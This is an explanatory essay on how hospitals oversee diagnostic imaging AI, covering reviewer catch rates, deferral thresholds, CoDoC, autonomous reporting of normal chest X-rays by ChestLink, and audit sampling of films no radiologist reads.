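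That comparison is between doctors with and without AI. To decide whether a doctor's approval adds anything, a hospital also needs to compare the doctor with AI to the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when the human alone was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Khoobi and colleagues' checklist fits the second pattern.

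This is probably because a reviewer needs to know when to trust the software, and someone who reads less accurately than the software is poorly placed to judge that. But the experiments measured average performance on a fixed set of images, which leaves out much of what approval is for. Nobody in them had seen the patient or could telephone another hospital, so the family doctor who remembered a four-year-old scan would have had no advantage. The evidence weakens the case for having radiologists re-read images that a program reads more accurately, but it is much less relevant to approval by someone who knows something the program does not.

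### Loss of skill

A catch rate measured today also depends on skills that doctors learned before the software arrived. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* argues that trainees are most at risk. A resident who opens a scan that AI has already flagged for bleeding doesn't have to search it without help, and learning to search is a large part of the training. The Shared CAIRE doctors also worried about this, mostly for their junior colleagues.

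In radiology, the claim that working with AI weakens doctors' own skills still rests largely on argument. The clearest measurement comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations performed without AI at four Polish centers before and after the centers began using it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may have contributed, but a drop of that size among practicing specialists is hard to dismiss.

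If radiologists lose skill in the same way, they will catch fewer of the software's errors and so override it less often. The falling override rate will look like growing confidence in a good product. Regular sessions without AI would preserve some skill and show whether it is declining, though they would use some of the time the software saves.

### What a reviewer needs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which someone has the job of monitoring the system and intervening. They judge it successful if it makes harm less likely or less severe. An overseer needs enough understanding to recognize a problem and enough control to act on it. Without both, they warn, oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for harm they can't prevent. To meet both conditions, a clinician who signs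 AI outputs needs time, information, authority and competence.

How long a check should take depends on the task. Three seconds was enough for the vendor's radiologist to dismiss most of the flags on the Dutch X-rays, because many were plainly false, but it would not be enough to search a chest film for a nodule that a draft had omitted. If a hospital sets staffing on the assumption that drafts halve reporting time, its radiologists will have to skip part of the check, even if the policy requires all of it.

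Clinicians reviewing the software's output most need information that it lacked. The hospitals' radiologists rejected three of the vendor's 47 findings because older images showed that the abnormality was known and had not changed. Doctors in Shared CAIRE also wanted to know where the AI's numbers came from and which guideline it had applied. Explanations of the software's reasoning are of limited use. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a randomized experiment in which systematically biased AI predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points, and showing them the AI's explanations did not prevent this drop.

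A clinician's authority to reject an AI recommendation depends partly on formal policy. Lawton and colleagues recommend that hospitals state in writing that they do not expect clinicians to defer to AI, since a doctor who rejects a recommendation and turns out to be wrong will have to explain the decision. That authority also depends on how much effort rejecting takes. If accepting takes one click but rejecting takes a new appointment or a written justification, the clinician will seldom use her right to refuse. Making both choices about equally easy would take little work.

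Lawton and colleagues also advise clinicians to use AI only within their existing expertise and to consult a human colleague when a case goes beyond it. The mammography and aneurysm experiments support this, because the readers who most needed help were the least able to recognize bad advice. This is a problem for hospitals that hope to use AI to let junior staff do senior work. Junior doctors' average accuracy may well improve, as it did in Khoobi and colleagues' study in Aachen, but they are poor safeguards against the software's mistakes.

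Even a reviewer with all four sees one case at a time, so she can correct a draft without learning that the software has made the same error at every other site since the last update. Gaube and colleagues therefore add a layer of systemic oversight, in which other people examine results across many cases and can retrain the system or change how staff use it. A radiology department would need to keep both the AI's original output and the signed version, and have someone reread a random sample of cases without seeing either. The sample must include cases where the radiologist accepted the AI's output, because those cases contain the uncaught errors.

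## Choosing which cases a person must approve

If a hospital knows how often its reviewers catch the software's errors and how often they overrule the software when it is right, it can calculate whether requiring approval lowers the error rate. For some combinations of software and reviewer, approval raises it. The hospital can do the same calculation for each case to find which ones are worth a reviewer's attention.

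### When approval lowers the error rate

Let e be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, d the catch rate and w the wrong-overrule rate. After a clinician has reviewed every output, some errors are AI mistakes that she let through, which make up e(1 − d) of all cases. The rest are correct outputs that she spoiled, which make up (1 − e)w. The error rate after approval is therefore:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)w

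Without approval, the error rate is e. Approval helps only if e·d, the errors she removes, exceeds (1 − e)·w, the errors she adds.

Suppose a reviewer catches half of the AI's mistakes (d = 50%) and wrongly changes one in 200 of its correct outputs (w = 0.5%). The table shows the results of her reviewing 10,000 cases with each of two hypothetical programs.

| AI error rate | Errors before review | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors after review |
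|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 100 | 49 | 149 (about 1.5%) |
| 0.5% | 50 | 25 | 50 | 75 (about 0.75%) |

The reviewer performs equally well in both rows, but she cuts the first program's errors by a quarter and increases the second's by half. She breaks even when the software's error rate is e = w/(d + w), here just under 1%. If the software keeps improving and she does not, she will eventually add more errors than she removes.

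The mammography experiment with planted errors gives much higher break-even points. At the rates measured there, approval by inexperienced readers would help only if the AI were wrong more than half the time, and approval by very experienced readers only if it were wrong more than 28% of the time. One-step differences in rating may inflate both figures.

It is easy to leave out *w*, the rate at which reviewers spoil correct outputs. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models how clinicians check AI readings of chest X-rays, and its basic model assumes that they only detect errors. Clinicians seemed to override a correct output in 4.9% of cases, but the researchers excluded these cases because there were so few. Yet a reviewer who spoils a correct output in 4.9% of all cases does more harm than good unless the AI is wrong more often than that, even if she catches every mistake.

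### Harm, time and delay

Counting errors treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary scan as equally bad. It also treats the reviewer's time as free. For a single case, let p be the probability that the AI's output is wrong, H the harm if a wrong output takes effect, and G the harm if the reviewer replaces a correct output with a wrong one. Let C be the cost of the review, including any harm from the delay. A person should review the case if:

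p·d·H > (1 − p)·w·G + C

The invented program from the first section flagged 235 of 1,000 scans, 190 of them wrongly, and cleared 765, five of them wrongly. Suppose an unnecessary follow-up counts as one unit of harm and a missed disease as 100, and the reviewer is the same as before. On average, her review of a cleared scan prevents 0.33 units of harm and adds almost none. Her review of a flagged scan prevents 0.40 units and adds 0.10, because each true flag she dismisses causes 100 units of harm. Reviewing either kind of scan therefore reduces harm by about the same amount, even though the program is wrong about four flags in five and fewer than one clearance in 100. If she dismissed one true flag in 50 instead of one in 200, reviewing flagged scans would produce almost no net reduction in harm.

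*AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* tested a similar way of choosing cases for human review in a simulation of liver cancer screening. In the best arrangement, radiologists re-examined the scans that the software had classified as showing no lesion or not needing recall. Their workload fell by 54.5%, and sensitivity was no worse than under the original procedure.

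The weights also affect where a developer sets the software's own threshold. Some comparisons of mammography software have used the Youden index, which weights sensitivity and specificity equally. *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds* adds a measure of net benefit to the choice of threshold.

*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) uses readings by 159 radiologists of 324 chest X-rays to test a method that chooses, for each case, between the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with AI. The method applies a fixed penalty for involving a radiologist. With no penalty, choosing case by case scored 0.025 higher than the best single arrangement, on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1. With a moderate penalty, the method kept radiologists involved in far more cases for cloudy areas in the lungs than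 for abnormalities around the heart. With a high enough penalty, it used the AI alone for every case.

### Where the assumptions fail

Both formulas treat d and w as fixed, but a reviewer's vigilance depends partly on how often she finds something wrong. If the 2% program errs so rarely that she becomes less vigilant and catches only one in five errors, the error rate after approval is 2.1%, slightly worse than with no review. A value of d that a hospital measures during a trial, when everyone is alert, may therefore no longer hold a year later.

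The AI and the reviewer also tend to make mistakes on the same images. A faint nodule behind the heart, for example, is hard for both to see. Studies that plant wrong advice on ordinary images may therefore overstate how often readers catch the software's real mistakes, which tend to occur on difficult images. To measure the real catch rate, d, a hospital has to collect cases that its own software got wrong.

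The formulas also depend on what counts as an error. The family doctor rejected the repeat CT because she remembered an older scan. A test of image reading would have scored the AI as correct and concluded that she had wrongly overruled it.

### Confidence scores and thresholds

The rule for single cases needs p, the chance that a given output is wrong. Deferral means estimating p and handing doubtful cases to a person. The idea is much older than current AI, and *Answer or Defer?* (2026) traces it to Chow's reject option, which formalized the trade-off between making errors and declining to answer.

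In the simplest version, the software gives every scan a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of disease. Developers then check the score's calibration, meaning how closely it matches the actual frequency of disease. They group scans with known diagnoses by score. If about 15% of the scans that scored near 0.15 show disease, staff can read the score as a probability. If 40% do, the developers have to correct it.

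The hospital then sets two thresholds. The software clears scans below the lower one and acts on scans above the upper one, and a person reviews those in between. Prescribing software that escalates some requests to a doctor works on the same principle.

The per-case rule gives the positions of the thresholds. Keep the harms and the reviewer from the earlier example, and let a review cost 0.1 units, a tenth of an unnecessary follow-up. For a scan with disease probability s:

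- A clearance is wrong with probability s. Review is worthwhile if 50s > 0.005(1 − s) + 0.1, which means s above about 0.2%.
- A flag is wrong with probability 1 − s. Review is worthwhile if 0.5(1 − s) > 0.5s + 0.1, which means s below 40%.

People read the scans with a probability of disease between 0.2% and 40%. This range is low because missing a disease does much more harm than a false alarm. If urgency or a staff shortage raised the burden of a review to 0.5 units, no scan would justify one.

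A lower threshold of 0.2% requires very good calibration at low scores, where calibration is hardest to check. Among 1,000 scans with that score, only about two patients would be ill, so a developer needs many thousands of low-scoring scans to tell a 0.2% risk from a 0.4% risk.

Many systems are far from that standard. *Answer or Defer?* cites audits in which the confidence scores of vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, averaged 0.82 to 0.97 on brain MRI questions they got wrong. A threshold of 0.8 would have let many of those answers through. Developers can obtain the confidence score in different ways, and *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) tests the effect of this choice on images of bowel tissue.

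The deferral rule, which decides what a person reviews, also matters. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) studied software that outlines structures in an image, with people reviewing only the doubtful parts. When they could review 10%, one global threshold removed 14.7% of the errors, while a rule that concentrated on the riskiest pixels removed 38.6% using the same uncertainty estimate.

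Sarah Verboom and her colleagues at Radboud University tested a mammography AI that estimates both the probability of cancer and how certain that estimate is. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the study, which used half of 41,469 past screening examinations to set thresholds and the other half to test them. The AI decided alone when the certainty was high enough, and two radiologists read the rest. The AI handled 38% of examinations, while the recall rate went from 23.9 to 23.6 per 1,000 and the cancer detection rate from 6.7 to 6.6. The AI would have confidently cleared only one woman whose cancer was found at screening, a 52-year-old with an early-stage tumor. However, the test half contained fewer than 200 cancers, so a small drop in detection could have gone unnoticed.

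Under this strategy, the AI alone would make about 19% of the recall decisions. Most women in surveys want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and Verboom suggests that the strategy may be more acceptable if radiologists also check the AI's recalls. That would add only four or five examinations per 1,000, by the study's figures. Still, no person would read the examinations the AI clears, which are far more numerous.

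### CoDoC

A middle band sends a case to a person when the AI is unsure, but this helps only if the person is likely to do better than the AI. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) built a system that makes this comparison, CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). Most of them worked at Google or its laboratory DeepMind, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2023.

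CoDoC learns from the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true answer, such as a biopsy result, in each past case. It does not need the images or access to the diagnostic software's workings, so a hospital can add it to a commercial product that it cannot modify. It estimates separate score distributions for diseased patients the clinicians caught, diseased patients they missed, healthy patients they cleared and healthy patients they flagged. It smooths these distributions so that a few odd cases don't distort them, then calculates whether the AI or the clinicians do better at each score. A setting controls how much weight this comparison gives to sensitivity relative to specificity. Where the clinicians do better, CoDoC defers to them, and they read the case without AI.

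The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two people read each image and a third may settle disagreements.

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to favor sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to favor specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

With deferral to double reading, the number of human reads per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues reported 25% fewer false positives with equal detection, although the rounded specificities in their table imply a reduction of about a fifth. In the version that favors sensitivity, specificity fell from 96.1% to 95.1%, which means about ten more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women. They counted this as no worse than double reading because they allowed a margin of five percentage points.

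In tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved the specificity of three of five commercial AI products, but not that of the two best. To find out whether a better deferral rule would have helped those two, the researchers gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases and allowing it up to ten separate deferral regions. It still gained almost nothing, because the radiologists were so much less accurate than these products that no range of scores was worth deferring to them.

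All of these tests simulated deferral on old records. Google DeepMind (2023) called the medical settings "hypothetical", and Dvijotham and colleagues asked for prospective studies. Their simulation assumed that a clinician reads a deferred case as she would have without the AI.

### What clinicians do with a deferred case

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 American clinicians. Each clinician treated nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, which pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can cause separately or together. They treated three cases without AI. For the remaining six, one group saw an AI score for every possible cause. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong scores and a few of the correct ones.

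| On conditions the AI tended to get wrong | No AI | Wrong AI score shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong scores brought overtreatment back to normal, but clinicians still withheld needed treatment as often as when they saw those scores. They had all confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some still took it to mean no diagnosis, or that the scores still on the screen drew their attention to the other causes. Missed treatment rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and two points among those who had. Training might therefore reduce the rise, although the two groups also differed in age and profession.

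*OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that deferral moves error instead of removing it, which slightly overstates the result because overtreatment did fall. But clinicians still did no better with deferral than without AI, even though Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, making their deferral rule far better than any real one. For a deferred case, d and w depend on what the screen tells the clinician. A hospital could avoid part of the problem by sending the whole case to the clinician without mentioning the AI.

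### Separate roles or joint reading

CoDoC gives each case to either the software or clinicians, not both. Pranav Rajpurkar, who researches medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued for this kind of division in a July 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) quotes Rajpurkar's complaint that radiologists are "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it".

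Rajpurkar's evidence includes an experiment with 227 radiologists, which *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarizes. On chest X-rays, the AI distinguished diseased from healthy patients better than 78% of the radiologists did, yet giving them its output did not improve their accuracy on average. They gave the output too little weight, which Rajpurkar calls automation neglect. In the approval formula, neglect raises w and automation bias lowers d, but neither can happen if the radiologist never sees the AI's answer.

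Rajpurkar and Topol describe three ways to separate the roles of AI and radiologists. In the first, the AI prepares the patient's history before the radiologist reads the scan. In the second, it drafts the conclusions and follow-up advice after the radiologist has read the scan. In the third, the case allocation model, the AI takes some cases alone, radiologists take others alone, and the two share the rest. Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* that Rajpurkar and Topol favor the third model. They want pilot programs first, with openly shared results, and a clinical certification process for the software.

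One argument for joint reading is that AI assistance often helps readers. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, found that AI raised readers' sensitivity on plain X-rays by 3.6 to 13 percentage points. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* concludes that software works best as a second reader, especially for people with little experience of bone images, because on its own it is about as good as an expert but not consistently better. Like the prostate MRI study, these comparisons of readers with and without AI don't show whether readers with AI do better than AI alone.

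Joint reading also gives every case a second check. In the pulmonary embolism study, about 15% of the clots that radiologists diagnosed were in cases where the software had found none. Under case allocation, a patient whom the AI confidently but wrongly clears gets no second check. Departments can also combine the two readings by rule. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* includes a "union" arrangement in which the more serious of the two opinions generally stands. This limits the harm when a radiologist wrongly dismisses the AI's flag but causes more false alarms, so it suits diseases where a miss is much worse than a recall.

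*Beyond autonomy*, an opinion article, argues that medicine needs AI teammates, not AI doctors. But one of its main pieces of evidence is an experiment in which, by its account, skilled clinicians became far less accurate with AI because they gave up correct judgments when the AI disagreed. This result is as good a reason to hide the AI's answer from clinicians as it is to distrust the AI.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI. It compared strict separation, in which either the AI or an unaided radiologist handles each case, with a mixed system that can also choose a radiologist with AI. The AI alone, the radiologists alone and the radiologists with AI were each right about 92% of the time. Strict separation was also 92% accurate. The mixed system reached 97.5%, and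 people handled 38% of the cases.

This favors a mixture like the one Rajpurkar has proposed for practice, in which AI reads the cases it is confident about, clinicians read the rest, and clinicians see the AI's output only when they are unsure. But the result is fragile. Sun and colleagues pooled the radiologists into one average reader, and a version of their system that was given only the type of finding, with no information about the image, did just as well. The system had apparently learned whom to rely on for each type of finding, such as fractures or fluid, rather than which X-rays were hard. The dataset contains only 324 X-rays, and *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* and *Delegation and Verification Under AI* use the same collection, so the three studies are not independent.

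Separating the roles is harder to justify for follow-up decisions than for reading images, because a confidence score computed from a scan cannot reflect what the family doctor knows about the patient.

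## Reporting normal chest X-rays without a radiologist

Companies already sell software that reads every chest X-ray, reports the ones it classifies as normal with high confidence, and leaves the rest to radiologists. According to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026), chest X-rays make up around 40% of diagnostic imaging, and many of them show nothing wrong. Britain has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report, so the alternative to an unchecked report is sometimes a long delay.

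### ChestLink

The best-known product is ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit. According to Oxipit's *UKIO 2024 highlights*, the software gives one of two results for each film: healthy with high confidence, or unable to rule out disease. For a healthy film, it writes a normal report, files it in the hospital's information system as the final report, and removes the film from the radiologists' list. All other films go to a radiologist. In effect, ChestLink has a lower threshold but no upper one, because it never reports an abnormal film by itself. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* attributes this limit partly to the subjectivity of radiologists' judgments.

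In March 2022, ChestLink received its CE mark, the European safety certification that allows a company to sell a device. A British company, behold.ai, said it had obtained clearance for a similar product in 2020. But The Verge's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU* notes that British regulators still required a radiologist to evaluate all of that product's decisions.

*First autonomous AI medical imaging application reads chest X-rays without radiologist involvement* describes three stages for introducing ChestLink at a hospital. First, an audit of old films shows what share the software could report. Next, Oxipit's medical staff and the hospital's radiologists check its reports on new films. The software reports alone only in the third stage. The audit matters because hospitals differ. Oxipit found that its software could confidently call between 17% and 47% of films normal,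 depending on the type of institution.

Before certification, the software processed more than 500,000 films under radiologists' supervision, and the company reported zero "clinically relevant" errors. This test is weaker than it sounds because automation bias may have made the radiologists too ready to agree with the software, and because the error count depends on who decides which errors are relevant.

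Where ChestLink works alone, most of the people whose X-rays it reads are healthy. *ChestLink benefits in preventive health check automation*, from ChestLink's vendor, Oxipit, describes a city polyclinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, that uses the software for employees' health checks. The software can report 26% of the polyclinic's X-rays, and those patients can go home without waiting for a radiologist. Oxipit's *Embracing AI for efficient chest X-ray reporting and quality assurance* describes another clinic that uses it for similar checks.

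Hospitals with sicker patients have been slower to adopt autonomous reporting. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands began working with Oxipit in 2018 and tested ChestLink on about 20,000 films. Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows* reports that the software could clear 15% to 20% of them with 99.9% sensitivity. Leiden has not adopted autonomous reporting because the law requires a physician to validate the result. It is exploring whether radiographers or physician assistants could do a preliminary check of the cleared films. That would cost less than a radiologist's time, but less experienced readers are the most likely to accept a wrong answer.

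*Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* describes a pilot at a clinic in Singapore, begun in January 2025, that uses a different product, Lunit INSIGHT CXR. When the software classifies a film as normal, the family doctor can look at it and act immediately instead of waiting for the radiologist, who still reports it by the next day. This saves the radiologists no work, but they can correct a wrong clearance within a day.

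ChestLink may soon spread further. Sectra (2026), a Swedish medical imaging company, completed its purchase of ChestLink's maker, Oxipit, in April. It plans to keep selling Oxipit's software in Europe and to seek approval in more countries. But recent buyers don't necessarily want the autonomous mode. When the German Medical Institute in Cyprus chose Oxipit's software in March, Oxipit (2026) listed detection, triage and pre-filled reports among the uses, all of which still involve a radiologist.

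### Accuracy in different populations

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial tool on chest X-rays from 1,529 patients at four hospitals around Copenhagen. AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* identifies the tool as ChestLink. Three chest radiologists first determined which X-rays were abnormal and which of those were critical. The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1% sensitivity) and 616 of the 617 critical ones.

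The software's sensitivity was above 99%, but its specificity was only 28%. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal films, or 7.8% of all films, so it would have saved these hospitals little work. It also cleared ten abnormal films, so one in every 13 films it would have reported as normal was abnormal. This proportion was high despite the software's sensitivity because 72% of the patients had abnormal films.

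Oxipit (2022) publicized a Finnish preprint that found a similar trade-off in primary care. On 10,000 chest X-rays, the AI had 99.8% sensitivity and 36.4% specificity, and it missed no critical findings. Nash and colleagues report that, across the field, sensitivity exceeds 99% when developers set the threshold for autonomous reporting, but specificity falls to between 28% and 67%.

The broadest recent summary, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026), is a rapid evidence assessment, a faster and less exhaustive form of systematic review. It pooled 11 studies and found a sensitivity of 97.8% and a specificity of 94.8%. The margin of error on the specificity runs from 53.0% to 99.7%, so the pooled figure is almost no guide to what a particular hospital should expect. The individual studies are more informative. The last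 column of this table is the number of films cleared divided by the number of abnormal films among them.

| Patients | Films | Abnormal | Sensitivity | Specificity | Abnormal films among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 1,529 | 72% | 99.1% | 28.0% | 1 in 13 |
| Singapore hospital | 20,944 | 61% | 97.6% | 69.1% | 1 in 20 |
| Moscow preventive checks | 575,549 | 45% | 99.9% | 100% | 1 in 1,088 |
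| Dutch hospitals | 1,670 | 13% | 92.0% | 60.0% | 1 in 49 |
| Korean health checks | 5,887 | 11% | 97.2% | 47.9% | 1 in 140 |
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 1.5% | 96.2% | 72.5% | 1 in 1,250 |
| Indian health system | 1,012,851 | 0.3% | 66.7% | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

Negative predictive value, shown in the last column, depends heavily on how many patients are ill. The program in India missed a third of the abnormal films, but because abnormal films were rare, only one in 1,000 of the films it cleared was abnormal.

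The Moscow row is hard to accept as it stands. It would be extraordinary for software to examine more than half a million films without one false alarm. The 45% abnormal rate is also odd for preventive checks, for which Vasilev and colleagues give a usual range of 1% to 20%. A likely explanation is that the study counted every flagged film as truly abnormal, which would make its specificity figure meaningless. The count of 290 misses among some 315,000 cleared films is more useful, provided someone checked those films thoroughly.

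The Moscow study is the review's only large prospective study under real working conditions, and members of the same team wrote the review. They rated the overall certainty of the evidence as low and judged five of the 11 studies, including the Danish one, to be at high risk of bias. They still concluded that such systems are ready for clinical practice. They describe their main result, a saving of 42.3% of films, as a weighted average, but it is the unweighted mean of 12 datasets, so 810 American films count as much as 1.3 million from the Emirates.

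Even the sensitivity of a single study can be uncertain. Nash and colleagues cite the Singapore study as one of two with sensitivities above 99%, whereas Vasilev and colleagues, who reconstructed most of the counts from published rates, give it 97.6%. The lower figure means more than twice as many misses.

### Ten thousand films

If a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays, 3,000 of them abnormal, software with 99% sensitivity would flag 2,970 of the abnormal films and clear the other 30. How much work it saves depends on its specificity.

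| | Specificity 28% | Specificity 67% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal films cleared | 1,960 | 4,690 |
| Abnormal films cleared | 30 | 30 |
| Total automatic reports | 1,990 | 4,720 |
| Automatic reports that are wrong | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Films left for radiologists | 8,010 | 5,280 |
| Abnormal films among those left | 37% | 56% |

Both columns show 30 misses, but the second hospital's saving is more than twice as large. A hospital can also increase its saving by accepting a lower sensitivity, as Leiden is considering. In this example, a seemingly small drop in sensitivity from 99.9% to 99% would increase the number of misses from three to 30.

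Radiologists would not have caught all 30 films. In the Danish study, the radiologists' original reports identified 72.3% of the abnormal films, against 99.1% for the software. At that rate, radiologists who read all 10,000 films would miss about 831 abnormal ones. If the software cleared its share first, the total missed would be about 853, because the radiologists would have caught roughly 22 of the 30. The real increase is probably smaller, since films the software misses are often hard for people too.

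But the total does rise. The software's higher sensitivity does not by itself prevent any misses, because the same radiologists still read every film it flags. It would help only if they looked harder at those films, and they have little reason to when the software flags four films in five, as it does in the first column. Radiologists might also read better if they had fewer films to read, though none of these studies shows that.

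The 72.3% figure also understates radiologists' performance. The reference readers labeled every abnormality, while a radiologist writing a report for another doctor may leave out an old scar on purpose. On critical films, the gap was much smaller, with the original reports scoring 93.5% and the software 99.8%. Other estimates vary with what counts as a miss. Vasilev and colleagues cite sensitivities for radiologists of 53.6% to 95.5%, depending on their experience and the disease. Oxipit counts only clinically significant errors and puts the error rate at one in 552 chest X-ray examinations, close to the one in 700 that Topff and colleagues confirmed in the Netherlands.

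The harm from the 30 misses depends on what the films show. One of the ten abnormal films that the software missed in Denmark was critical, which would suggest about three critical films in 30, although an estimate based on one film is very rough. Missing a healed rib fracture or a slightly enlarged heart that the doctor already knows about would change nothing. Missing a collapsed lung or pneumonia would matter a great deal, but the patient feels ill and is likely to come back within days, and the doctor who ordered the film may notice the problem.

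The most harmful finding to miss is probably a small lung cancer. It may cause no symptoms for months, and a normal report gives the patient and doctor a reason to stop looking. A hospital choosing software should therefore ask for its sensitivity for lung nodules, since a program could have 99% sensitivity for "any abnormality" and still miss many nodules.

### What "normal" means

Radiologists have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. The strictest definition excludes films with any chronic change or anatomical variation. Plesner and colleagues used that definition and put films with only minor, insignificant findings in a separate category, "unremarkable". In 2024, Plesner's group published a study of automatic reporting for unremarkable films. A wider definition lets software clear more films, but the software then has to classify visible findings as insignificant more often.

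Whether a chest X-ray counts as normal depends on the patient. Nash and colleagues point out that an X-ray might be normal for an old man with chronic lung disease but abnormal for a healthy 25-year-old. After chest surgery, some air or fluid is expected, and the radiologist has to decide whether there is too much. They want the profession or regulators to agree on a definition of normal before hospitals start reporting these X-rays without a radiologist, and they want manufacturers to disclose the definition they used. Without that disclosure, a hospital can't tell whether a product that reports 40% of X-rays as normal is better than one that reports 20%, or just has looser criteria.

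A report can also be inadequate when the X-ray is truly normal. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear, because an X-ray can miss lung cancer. A radiologist who reads the request can note this in the report. Software that analyzes only the image writes the same normal report for this patient as for a nurse starting a new job. This is not an error by the usual measures, so the case would not appear among the 30 misses.

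Leiden and Oxipit ran into this difficulty when they first tried to automate whole reports. They gave up because they could not bring enough of the clinical context into the software. A fairly simple precaution would be to restrict automatic reports to certain requests. A hospital could let the software clear films for job applicants, but send any film to a radiologist if the request mentions weight loss, coughing up blood or suspected cancer. This would save less time, but the excluded patients are the ones most harmed by a report that says only "normal".

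### Auditing films that no one reads

When software wrongly reports an X-ray as normal, patients and staff rarely complain, so the hospital has to look for these errors. If a radiologist also reports the X-ray, the hospital can compare the two answers and investigate any differences. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024) recommends this comparison as an ongoing check, but it is impossible for X-rays that no radiologist reads. Hospitals can't rely on incident reports either, because staff report few problems with medical devices.

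Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared films. The hospital can use the rule of three to decide how many they should read. If an audit of n films finds no misses, the hospital can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/n. To see why, let p be the miss rate, meaning the share of cleared films that are actually abnormal. The chance that n randomly chosen films include no abnormal one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3.

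If an audit of 300 films finds no misses, it puts the miss rate below about 1%. An audit of 3,000 with no misses puts it below 0.1%. In the example with 67% specificity, the true rate was 0.6%, so an audit of 300 films would find no misses about 15% of the time, and the hospital might wrongly conclude that the software was almost perfect. With 28% specificity, the software clears fewer than 2,000 films, too few to establish the 0.1% limit even if the hospital reread them all. Smaller hospitals would need to pool their audits.

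The rule applies only when the audit finds no misses. With one miss the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and with two to about 6.3/n. The rule also assumes that the second reader finds every abnormality. If she finds 70%, an audit with no misses gives a limit of about 4.3/n. She will probably miss more if she knows the software has cleared all the films, so the hospital should mix them into her ordinary list without marking them.

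The result also holds only for the patients and software in the sample. Nash and colleagues mention studies in which sensitivity was lower for minority ethnic groups. An overall audit could hide such a difference, and showing that a group's miss rate is below 1% requires 300 films from that group. Accuracy can also drift when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine or starts treating different patients. After either change, or a software update, the earlier films are only weak evidence of current accuracy, and the audit has to start again.

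Random audits find a fault only after the software has issued some wrong reports. To catch faults sooner, Brady and colleagues suggest testing whether a film resembles the films used to train the software, and comparing the software's answer with another program's. Vasilev and colleagues propose running two independent programs on every film and clearing it only if both agree. They calculate that this would reduce the cost saving only from 43.7% to 40.4%, which is plausible because software is cheap compared with radiologists. They also expect it to eliminate clinically significant errors, which is too optimistic because two programs can easily miss the same faint nodule.

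### The dispute among radiologists

In 2020, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) asked the FDA not to create an approval route for autonomous imaging AI yet. Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* reports that their letter specifically included software that identifies normal examinations. The two societies argued that programs often performed poorly on new groups of patients and that no one had a reliable way to ensure they stayed accurate. They wanted the FDA to wait until supervised AI was more widely used and had a documented safety record.

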